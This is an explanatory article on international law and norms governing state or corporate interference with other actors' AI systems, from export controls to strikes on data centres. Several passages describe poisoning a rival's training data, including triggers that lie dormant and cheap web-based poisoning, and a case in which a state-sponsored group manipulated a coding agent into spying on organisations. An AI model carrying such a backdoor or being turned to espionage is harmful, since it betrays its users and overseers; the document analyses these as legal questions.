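# International norms on when states or companies should intervene against other actors' AI deployments

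## What it means to intervene against another actor's AI

An intervention is an act, taken without another actor's consent, that is meant to stop, degrade or prevent that actor's use or development of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples include a developer closing a customer's account, a trade ministry blocking exports of advanced chips, and a military attacking a data centre with drones. No treaty deals specifically with such acts. Any limits on them come from a mixture of general international law, national statutes and looser expectations about how states and firms should behave.

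Purpose and consent limit what counts as intervention. A company that launches a better product may ruin a rival's business, but this is not intervention because the company did not set out to disable the rival's system. Inspections of data centres are not intervention when two states agree to inspect each other's, because both have consented. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, barred its own employees from using the American coding tool Claude Code from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). This also falls outside the definition, because Alibaba was choosing its own tools.

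### Why outsiders can reach an AI system

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computation. A developer feeds data through specialised chips and adjusts the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Running the finished model also requires chips, every time a person or a program sends it a request. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs so many chips that developers gather them in data centres. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest of these use as much power as small cities. Epoch AI also notes in its definition of an AI data centre that the same site can be used for both training and deployment.

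Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Some companies publish their sites' addresses. Researchers find others through permits and news reports, which they check against satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used such records to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. This best-known public count leaves out more than half of that power, though intelligence services presumably know of more sites.

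Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare data centres to airfields, because even an advanced aircraft has to land somewhere an enemy can find. In their model of competition between states, they also identify the inputs a data centre needs, which are chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff. A rival can restrict the supply of any of these without touching the building.

A model's weights are a computer file that can be stored in many places at once. When a developer publishes them (an "open-weight" release), anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible, and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. Bombing the data centre that trained an open-weight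 model would leave the downloaded copies intact, though it might limit how many could run at once, because running thousands takes a great deal of hardware.

At least for now, outsiders can disrupt an AI system more easily during training than afterward. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that large initial training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. If a developer can reach a dangerous ability with a little extra training on an existing model, rivals may get no warning and have no large training run to target. A state that wants to stop a system therefore has a reason to act before the weights exist or spread, but that is also when it knows least about what the system will do.

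### Who acts against whom

Both the intervener and the target can be either a state or a company, which gives four forms.

A state may act against another state, for instance by disrupting an AI system the other's armed forces operate. The nearest precedents involve older technologies. Barnett and Scher list US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, US cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work.

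States more often intervene against foreign companies, because companies build most frontier AI. Restrictions on selling chips to Chinese developers are the usual example.

A company may also act against a state. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent into spying on roughly thirty organisations (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A developer that shuts out such a group is cutting off a government's operation, even if the account is not in the government's name.

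Companies also act against each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links those defences to delays at Chinese laboratories, including the late arrival of Z.AI's flagship model, GLM-5.5. It also attributes the delays to new American limits on computing power, so the effect of the companies' own measures is unclear.

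The boundary between states and companies is less clear than this scheme suggests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites US defence awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and suggests that government and developers may grow closer still. A rival government may then treat a private laboratory as an arm of the state, and its refusal of service as a hostile official act. The distinction still matters because international law places duties on states that it does not place directly on companies.

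### From refused service to physical strikes

A mild form of intervention is for a supplier to cut off access, sometimes under orders. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 has since returned to general sale, but *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes from the episode that other countries have access only as long as the producing state allows it. China may gain similar control. In July 2026 The News International, citing Reuters, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to top Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

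A government can also block a foreign system in its own country, as Italy's data-protection authority did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The block doesn't affect the system's operation elsewhere. This is the easiest form of intervention to defend, because the state is governing its own territory.

American export controls long concentrated on shipments of chips, but a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security released in November 2026 also covers computing power that customers use remotely. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores a little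 under 16,000 on this US government measure of chip capacity, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, a tiny installation compared with Project Rainier. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed. Operators already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese customer may therefore need a US licence to keep serving that customer.

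In covert cyber sabotage, the intervener enters the other side's machines. Fast16, a piece of malware from 2005 that researchers at the security company SentinelOne described in April 2026, tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. It spread from computer to computer so that an entire facility would produce equally wrong numbers (The Hacker News, 2026), and an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would have got the same wrong answer. SentinelOne also found signs that the United States may have written fast16, which SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports only as a possibility. This kind of sabotage could suit AI well, because training a model is also a long calculation that nobody can check by hand. A saboteur might not need to break in if they can plant corrupt examples in the training data,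 which is known as data poisoning. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupt examples needed stayed nearly constant however large the data set grew.

One form of intervention is seizing the hardware. In Operation Gatekeeper, US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash while breaking up an alleged smuggling network that served China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The most extreme form is a physical strike, which was hypothetical until March 2026, when Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

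Several authors arrange acts like these as a ladder. Barnett and Scher put cyberattacks and model poisoning on the lower rungs and the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains at the top. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), their proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The order roughly reflects how alarming each act looks, but it is a poor guide to how much the act harms the target. A strike disables one building, while an export rule can hold back a whole country's industry for years. Where an act takes place also matters. Customs officers who seize smuggled chips at their own border are doing ordinary police work, but soldiers who took the same chips from a warehouse abroad would cause a crisis between the two governments.

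### Law, norm and policy

Law, norms and policy are often confused. Law is binding, and for states it comes mainly from treaties and from custom, meaning general practice that states accept as obligatory. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not any law backs it. Policy is what a particular government or company has decided to do, and it can change quickly.

The June 2026 directive shows all three at once, and it illustrates how an act can be lawful and still break an expectation that many people hold. Washington relied on its export-control law, and its decision to use that law against these two models was policy. Anthropic complied with the order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued for a norm that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded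 in technical facts. By the company's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

Four terms of international law recur in disputes of this kind. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars the use of force, which lawyers judge mainly by its scale and effects. Non-intervention is the rule against coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. The rule is narrower than the everyday meaning of "intervention", so a company that stops selling to a foreign ministry intervenes in the broad sense without breaching the rule. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that an injured state uses to press a wrongdoing state to comply with the law. Proportionality limits the harm or scale of an act relative to a legitimate aim, though its exact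 meaning varies between bodies of law.

An intervention is pre-emptive if the intervener believes an attack is imminent, for example because crews are readying missiles on the launch pad. It is preventive if the intervener expects the threat to mature later, as with a weapons plant still under construction. Politicians have a strong incentive to describe preventive action as pre-emptive, because self-defence is much easier to claim when an attack is imminent.

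### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, State A believes that within six months a company in State B will deploy an AI system able to run major cyber operations unaided. The company will run it from a data centre in State B that also serves banks and hospitals.

The hypothetical case is close to the espionage campaign of 2025, in which the AI already did most of the tactical work, from scouting networks and breaking in to moving between machines and collecting data. The case removes the human operators and raises the stakes. It deliberately leaves open how good State A's evidence is, whether State B's government directs the company or only hosts it, and whether copies of the weights already exist elsewhere.

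State A could press its own companies to cut off the developer, bar the system from its networks, deny chips to the data centre, corrupt the training run, intercept hardware on its way to State B, or bomb the data centre. With six months to go, any of these acts would appear to be preventive.

To be useful to State A or State B, a norm would have to define which actions it bars, which might include bombing, corrupting a training run, or even refusing to sell chips. It would also have to specify how early State A may act, what proof it needs, and how much harm to banks and hospitals its aim could excuse. Because many companies will build systems with dangerous uses, State A also needs selectivity criteria, which are tests for choosing which cases justify intervention. It may apply a national-interest test, which requires that its own important interests be at stake. The norm would also have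 to establish who decides whether the conditions are met, since State A is both the accuser and the party with the most to gain from a finding that they are. Finally, it would have to establish who enforces that decision if State A intervenes anyway or State B's company deploys anyway.

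## What international law already forbids and permits

Because no treaty covers State A's problem, its lawyers would have to rely on general rules. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by a United Nations body of legal experts, is the standard statement of how those rules operate. Under it, a state acts wrongfully when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The lawyers would therefore check first whether State A's plan would break a rule, because State A needs a justification only if it would, however hostile the plan is. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion, and *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) gives the example of cutting off diplomatic relations.

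### Consent and Security Council authority

If State B's government invites State A's engineers to shut the system down, their work is lawful as long as they stay within the terms of the invitation. The consent has to come from the state, so a company executive cannot give it by secretly handing over the company's passwords.

The UN Security Council can authorise military force, including bombing, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It can act on a threat to the peace without waiting for an attack, so a state worried about an AI system expected in six months could go to the Council now. But each of the five permanent members has a veto, and they include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. A resolution against a system in either country, or in a close ally of either, is hard to imagine.

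### Does the act amount to force?

Without consent or the Council's authority, State A must not breach the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the Charter. Bombing the data centre is plainly force. For less obvious cases, lawyers usually begin with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (the Nicaragua case), which concerned American support for the "contra" rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court found that the United States had used force by mining Nicaragua's waters, attacking its ports, oil installations and a naval base, and arming and training the rebels. It found that sending the rebels money was not force, though it was unlawful on other grounds.

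The African Union (2024), in its common position on international law in cyberspace, assesses whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional violence. An operation is likely to qualify if those who launch it expect it to cause comparable physical damage, injury or death. The position's examples include permanently disabling critical infrastructure. Few known operations come close to this threshold. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was a use of force. But no state has said so, according to Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*.

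If State A corrupts the training run, the company ends up with a useless model but no machine breaks, so this is probably not force. The same operation could be a use of force if State A's planners could expect their malware to spread from the company's servers to the hospitals' systems and patients to die as a result. Whether intercepting hardware counts as force depends on where and how it is done. Customs officers who seize chips in State A's own port use no force against State B, but a navy that boards State B's cargo ship on the high seas comes much closer, and would also have to justify the boarding under the law of the sea.

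### Does it coerce the other state?

An act that falls short of force can still breach the rule of non-intervention. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that an act breaches this rule only if it is coercive and concerns a matter reserved to the target state (its *domaine réservé*). *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) lists elections, language policy and crisis management among these matters.

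State B's decision to let a company build a powerful AI system almost certainly belongs on that list. The International Court of Justice treated domestic policy as a state's own affair unless it violates an international obligation, and no treaty forbids building such a system. American officials had sometimes justified intervening in a country by pointing to its level of armaments, but the Court treated those remarks as statements of policy, not of law. State A therefore can't rely on the danger of the system alone to justify intervening.

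Using the system against other countries is different, because State B has no reserved right to decide what happens in State A's networks. Schmitt applies this reasoning to defenders who disable the source of an ongoing cyberattack, and concludes that they usually don't breach the rule of non-intervention. The same sabotage by State A might therefore break the rule in the third month, while the company is still training its model, but not in the seventh, when the system is attacking State A.

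States have not agreed on a definition of coercion. Under Schmitt's definition, an act is coercive only if it removes an option, so that a reasonable state in the target's position would no longer consider it. Influence alone is not enough. The African Union uses a broader definition, under which a policy designed to restrain another state's will can be coercive even if it leaves that state some choice, and even if it fails.

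Economic pressure usually falls short of coercion. Nicaragua complained that the United States had ended its aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and finally imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard any of this as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention. That rule therefore permits the most common interventions against AI. State A may forbid its chipmakers to supply State B's company, order its cloud providers to close the company's accounts, and bar the company's AI system from its own networks. Trade treaties between the two states might still prohibit these measures.

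Whether sabotage breaches the rule against intervention depends more on its purpose than its target. Schmitt imagines a state that uses ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, against another country's only international port. The attack coerces the country in a reserved matter if it is meant to force the country's trade through the attacking state's logistics network, but not if the attackers only want money. By the same reasoning, State A would breach the rule if it kept ruining training runs until State B banned such systems. If State A secretly spoiled a single run and made no demand, State B's government would remain free to support another attempt and might never learn of the interference.

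A secret saboteur thus gets more lenient treatment than one who issues an ultimatum, which is odd for a rule that protects political independence. State B's lawyers would prefer Australia's definition, also reported by Schmitt, which covers acts that effectively deprive a state of the ability to control or decide a sovereign matter. Repeated sabotage of a country's training runs takes a choice away from that country, even if it doesn't know why the runs fail.

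### Does it breach sovereignty?

States disagree about whether sabotage carried out over a computer network is unlawful just because it takes place on another state's territory, even if it coerces nobody. The law on physical intrusion is much clearer. The International Court of Justice held that American aircraft had infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty simply by flying through its airspace without permission.

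The African Union, which has 55 member states, holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, regardless of how much harm it causes. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this "pure" sovereignty, as opposed to "relative" sovereignty, which depends on effects. France took a similar position in 2019. Schmitt reports that its Ministry of the Armies regards any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems, and any effects a state produces on French territory by digital means, as a breach of sovereignty.

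Most Western governments accept that sovereignty is a rule but require some harm before they consider it violated. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) identifies this view with the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of cyber law by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre. Under the Manual, a violation requires physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function. A 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives, which would meet this test if a state was responsible.

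The United Kingdom does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. Its attorney general said in 2018 that no specific rule prohibits cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention. The United States has avoided taking a position, saying in 2021 only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

Applied to three things that State A might do inside the data centre's computers, the positions give different answers:

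| Position | Copying the model's weights | Corrupting the training run | Permanently disabling the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is unlawful (African Union, France) | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Harmful effects are required (Tallinn Manual, Japan) | Generally lawful | Disputed | Unlawful |
| There is no separate rule (United Kingdom) | Lawful unless coercive | Lawful unless coercive | Lawful unless coercive or forcible |

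The exception for governmental functions could apply to State A even if it did no damage. Only State B may enforce the law on its territory. Schmitt therefore concludes that police violate another country's sovereignty if they break into criminals' computers there without its consent, whether to disable the computers or to collect evidence. State A would be doing much the same thing if it announced that it was enforcing a safety standard and switched the system off remotely.

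Kurosaki explains the split mainly by interests. African states have mostly been the targets of intrusions and want protection, while the British and American agencies that enter foreign networks want freedom to operate. AI is upsetting this division of interests, because the United States and the United Kingdom now describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, but their own legal positions leave the intrusions they most fear unregulated. Stealing a copy of a model's weights, for example, causes no damage and does not coerce a government.

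Several scholars think the strict view, which does not require harmful effects, is becoming dominant. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that requiring such effects was never convincing and has become very hard to defend since the African Union's statement. Kurosaki also expects customary law to move toward the strict view, but acknowledges that states do not make custom by majority vote.

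States spy on each other constantly, which looks like practice against the strict rule. Drawing on the Nicaragua judgment, Kurosaki responds that a state that breaks a rule while denying that it did so leaves the rule intact. China and Russia have denied the intrusions that others blame on them. But this argument is weaker for the United Kingdom, which says openly that no such rule exists, because a public legal claim of that kind can keep a custom from forming. The largest single bloc of states supports the strict view, which is probably gaining ground but isn't yet settled law.

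### Poisoning a rival's training data

Corn and Jensen asked whether international law would allow the United States to corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They observe that China's mass collection of data gives it an advantage, and that small changes to a data set can have large effects on the finished system.

China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so the United States cannot justify acting against it as self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so the United States cannot justify countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to another state's unlawful act.

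A state needs a justification only for an unlawful act, and Corn and Jensen think some data poisoning would break no rule. It is unlikely to amount to a use of force. Whether it coerces China depends mainly on the outcome the United States intends, but also on where the data came from and how important the data is at that stage of development. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes either cyber sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself. They conclude that the United States could lawfully slow China's progress with carefully designed operations, though they do not recommend that it try.

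The African Union would reject a step in this argument, because Corn and Jensen test data poisoning against the rules on force and non-intervention but not against a separate rule of sovereignty. Corn had already published his position on whether such a rule exists in a 2017 article he co-wrote, which Schmitt cites in connection with the British view. If the African Union is right, an American operative would break the law just by logging in to a Chinese developer's servers, however carefully the poison was designed.

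A saboteur can plant corrupt examples on the public web, where developers gather much of their training data, without breaking into any system. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned portions of the data sets behind major AI models for as little as $60. The African Union's ban on unauthorised access doesn't obviously cover this method. The French position might, because it extends to any effects that a state produces on French territory by digital means. The two best-known versions of the strict view may therefore differ on whether this kind of sabotage is unlawful.

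A poisoned model is also a problem for any legal test that requires harmful effects. The model may behave normally for months or years, until a particular trigger appears in its input. One can argue that it lost functionality when it was poisoned, but as Kurosaki points out, nobody can demonstrate the loss until the model misbehaves. Under such a test, the law therefore protects the victim only after the damage is done.

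Corn and Jensen's conclusion therefore holds on the British view, is arguable if the law requires harmful effects, and fails on the African Union's view whenever the saboteur has to break in. Because the law is unsettled, if State A corrupts the training run, both its legal defence and State B's accusation can be credible.

### Self-defence

Bombing the data centre without consent or the UN Security Council's approval could be lawful only as self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". The defender may do only what is necessary and proportionate to repel the attack, must report to the Security Council, and loses the right once the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace (Buchan, 2023, *Non-forcible measures and the law of self-defence*).

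An armed attack is graver than other uses of force. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, even if Nicaragua's government was behind the shipments, so the United States had no right to respond with force. A company that trains a model is much further from an armed attack than a government that arms rebels.

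Corn and Jensen extend self-defence to imminent attacks. The African Union calls this controversial and favours a narrow reading. State A has a weak case on either view because it knows what the system will be able to do but has no evidence that anyone has decided to attack.

Suppose the company does deploy the system, and it disables State A's power grid for weeks. Damage on that scale could amount to an armed attack, but State A would have to show who was responsible. The African Union holds that the right of self-defence arises only if the attack is attributable to a state. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2004, as Buchan recounts, when it rejected Israel's claim that its wall in occupied Palestinian territory was a defence against armed groups. The United States and some other governments have claimed a wider right in their campaigns against terrorists. If the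 narrower view is correct and the company acted alone, State A could not lawfully bomb the data centre, even during the attack.

State A might prefer to switch the system off through a cyber operation, which would do less harm but may be harder to justify legally than a bombing. Most international lawyers treat self-defence purely as an exception to the ban on force. They would classify a response that falls short of force as a countermeasure, which must meet extra conditions. Buchan argues that self-defence covers whatever is necessary to repel an armed attack, whether or not it involves force. He points to the Falklands War of 1982, when some states justified their economic sanctions against Argentina as collective self-defence. His reading is more sensible here, because under the majority view a victim could bomb a building at once but might have to give notice before disabling the computers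 inside it.

### Countermeasures

Without an armed attack, an injured state usually has to rely on countermeasures to justify breaking its own obligations. Dias illustrates countermeasures with the 2022 ransomware attacks on Costa Rica, in which two criminal groups based in Russia paralysed the tax and customs systems and shut doctors out of their patients' records. If a state was responsible for the attacks, or had wrongfully failed to stop them, Costa Rica could lawfully have tried to disable the servers involved or frozen that state's assets.

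Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's text set strict conditions on countermeasures. State B must already have committed a wrongful act that injures State A. State A must aim to make State B comply, not to punish it, and should as far as possible choose a measure that it can undo. It must call on State B to comply, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate, although it may skip the notice and the offer if it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. The measure must be commensurate with the injury, and State A must end it once State B complies. Article 50 excludes any threat or use of force, so State A cannot bomb the data centre as a countermeasure.

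State A does not meet the first condition, because training a model does not breach any duty State B owes it. The articles do not permit countermeasures against a wrong that is only expected. According to Schmitt, most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a state that acts on a mistaken belief about the facts is responsible for the consequences, though some would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake.

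State A's allies have even fewer legal options. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged acts could have taken proportionate countermeasures, not the United States on their behalf. Dias finds growing support, especially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for letting other states respond to serious breaches of obligations that protect a collective interest, but not enough evidence to call it a right. Uninjured states may still help the victim take its own countermeasures. A small country under attack from an AI system may be unable to respond without foreign technical help.

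The dispute over sovereignty also affects countermeasures, because the strict view prohibits State A's sabotage but makes more of State B's conduct wrongful. If State B's intelligence service had broken into State A's networks only to observe, the African Union's view would treat that as a breach, and State A might respond with an intrusion of its own. On the British view, neither intrusion breaks any rule. Kurosaki regards this as a trap for the United States and the United Kingdom. If a rival stole the weights of their best models, they would have no clear basis for calling the theft unlawful, and therefore none for countermeasures, which would leave them with sanctions, indictments and expulsions. The strict camp's position is also unsettled, because the African Union expressly reserved its view on whether countermeasures in cyberspace are lawful.

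### The duty to control one's own territory

State B could break international law without attacking anyone. In the Corfu Channel case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The African Union applies this duty, known as due diligence, to computer networks, although not every government accepts that it binds states online. A state must take whatever measures are feasible with its own resources to prevent or stop a wrongful act that it knows or should know about, but it does not have to succeed. An accuser cannot presume that a government knows about everything that happens on its territory.

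If State B breached this duty, State A would have the prior wrong that a countermeasure requires. Schmitt accepts that the victim might then direct a countermeasure at the private group carrying out the attack. State A could enter the data centre's computers and shut off the company's system without having to show that the company was acting for State B.

Timing is still a problem for State A because, under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's text, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. State B is therefore not in breach while the company trains its model, even if State B ignores every warning. That changes once the system begins attacking State A's networks. If State B received detailed evidence in the second month and then let the attacks run for weeks, State A would have a strong case. If State B cut the company's power on the first day, but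 the system kept running on copies of the weights in other countries, State B may have met its duty, in which case State A would have no wrongful act to respond to.

This gives State A a legal reason to share its evidence early, since State B could not then claim it did not know. But a warning gives the company time to strengthen its defences or move the weights, and the evidence may expose the spy who supplied it.

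### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even if State B has done nothing wrong. Schmitt points out that a state may do so without knowing who is behind a threat, and even against a state that bears no responsibility for the situation. Necessity is therefore the justification most likely to cover sabotage before the system is deployed.

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's text sets strict conditions for pleading necessity. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole. A state that has contributed to the situation cannot plead necessity.

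The usual example of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The oil was already leaking, however, and Britain had tried other remedies first. Hungary had less success when it pleaded necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that the plea exists in customary law, but was not convinced that Hungary had no other way to deal with the dangers it feared.

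State A would face the same objection, because it can still withhold chips, bar the system from its networks and take its evidence to State B's government. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. Sabotaging one data centre also may not remove the peril if other copies of the weights exist. State A would also have to establish the peril objectively. A distant danger can qualify if it is certain enough, but forecasts of an unfinished model's capabilities are far from certain.

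The banks and hospitals are another obstacle to the plea, because shutting down the whole data centre would probably impair State B's essential interests. State A would have its strongest case if its operation ruined only the training run. State B could also object that State A had helped to create the danger, for instance by letting its firms sell chips to the company, although a minor contribution would not defeat the plea.

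Necessity cannot excuse a bombing. Article 26 of the International Law Commission's text rules out this defence for any breach of a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which no state may depart, and the African Union counts the ban on force among these norms. Even if State A used only sabotage and its plea of necessity succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether it would have to compensate for the loss, which could be very large for a ruined training run at a frontier data centre.

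## How early a state may act, and on what evidence

State A expects the company's system to be ready in six months. If State A bombs the data centre before then and claims self-defence, its lawyers will have to show either that an attack is imminent or that the law lets a state act before one is.

### The Caroline formula and the last window

In 1837 British forces near Niagara Falls destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Its response also had to stay within the limits of that necessity. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, treats the exchange as the foundation of the customary law on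 self-defence.

Lawyers traditionally read the formula to mean that a state may strike first only immediately before the other side attacks, which leaves as much time as possible for diplomacy. State A would fail this test because it has half a year to deliberate.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some lawyers thought the rule too strict for enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Michael Schmitt proposed a replacement in 2003 and restates it in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under his "last window of opportunity" test, a state may strike first if its adversary has irrevocably committed to an attack, the adversary can carry it out, and the state must act now or lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and is lawful only if the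 Security Council authorises it.

The test's name is a little misleading, because a closing window is only one of its conditions. State A might well prove that it will lose its chance to act once the company copies the weights to servers abroad, but it would still have to prove that someone had decided to attack.

Oakley would relax the rule further by treating imminence as one factor in a wider test of necessity. The adversary must threaten or commit an armed attack or something equivalent, alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable, and competent intelligence must indicate that force is required now. A long weapons build-up can count towards the first condition if the state has the intent and ability to use the weapons. Oakley is concerned about states approaching "strategic immunity", the point at which attacking them would do the attacker too much harm.

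This reading fits awkwardly with Webster's wording, which requires a necessity "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A government whose chance to act runs out over several months has time to deliberate and usually some choice of means.

### Why AI might justify acting sooner

Advocates of earlier action argue that harm from advanced AI could be irreversible, and that the chance to prevent it could pass before anyone sees an attack. Their usual example is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the sabotage regime MAIM, expect superintelligence to give the first state that controls it a "strategic monopoly" on power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that this state could then limit or eliminate its rivals' AI programmes.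 A rival that had waited for an armed attack might by then be unable to respond.

States could also have very little time to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that lasts minutes, hours or days. Most governments need longer than that to meet and agree on how to interpret their intelligence reports.

The US State Department has made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In a footnote to *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), its legal defence of the war against Iran, it argues that the last effective opportunity to protect civilians from a nuclear attack by a "rogue" regime comes before that regime has the weapon.

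The case for acting early depends largely on whether AI could disarm a major power. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could rehearse such an operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed State A could wait, because it would still be able to retaliate. The case for acting early would then be strongest for states without nuclear weapons, which are also the least able to survive the response.

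Governments could act on the argument even if it is wrong. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a technically impossible disarming strike could still provoke a preventive attack.

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose using AI forecasts to justify early force. They imagine a machine that in 2021 forecasts a grave attack in 2029. Force is clearly not the last resort in 2021, so present law forbids it. They would instead apply the last-resort test to the situation in 2029, because the machine has already worked through every alternative, much as a chess engine works through every move. They admit that this is highly controversial. The comparison with chess is also weak, because both players can see the whole board, whereas governments conceal their capabilities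 and sometimes change their minds.

### Replies from just-war theory

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) also argues that a state may strike first without waiting until the last moment, provided it faces a "sufficient threat". This means that the other side shows a manifest intent to injure, that it is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and that waiting would greatly magnify the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this standard in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. He did not think a rival's growing power was enough.

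State A can make a fair case that waiting magnifies its risk. It has much more trouble showing that a company intends harm, because training a model to sell to customers does not show an intent to injure anyone. Jeff McMahan's *Comment on Striking First* explains why intent matters morally as well as legally. People become liable to harm by doing something wrong, so a country that is not yet responsible for an unjust threat has not given others this ground for attacking it.

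David Luban's 2004 article "Preventive War" argues that the rule against striking first is justified because it helps to prevent wars, not because it protects state sovereignty. A general licence to use force against distant threats would make wars too frequent and too routine. If two suspicious rivals both held such a licence, each would have a reason to strike first for fear that the other was about to.

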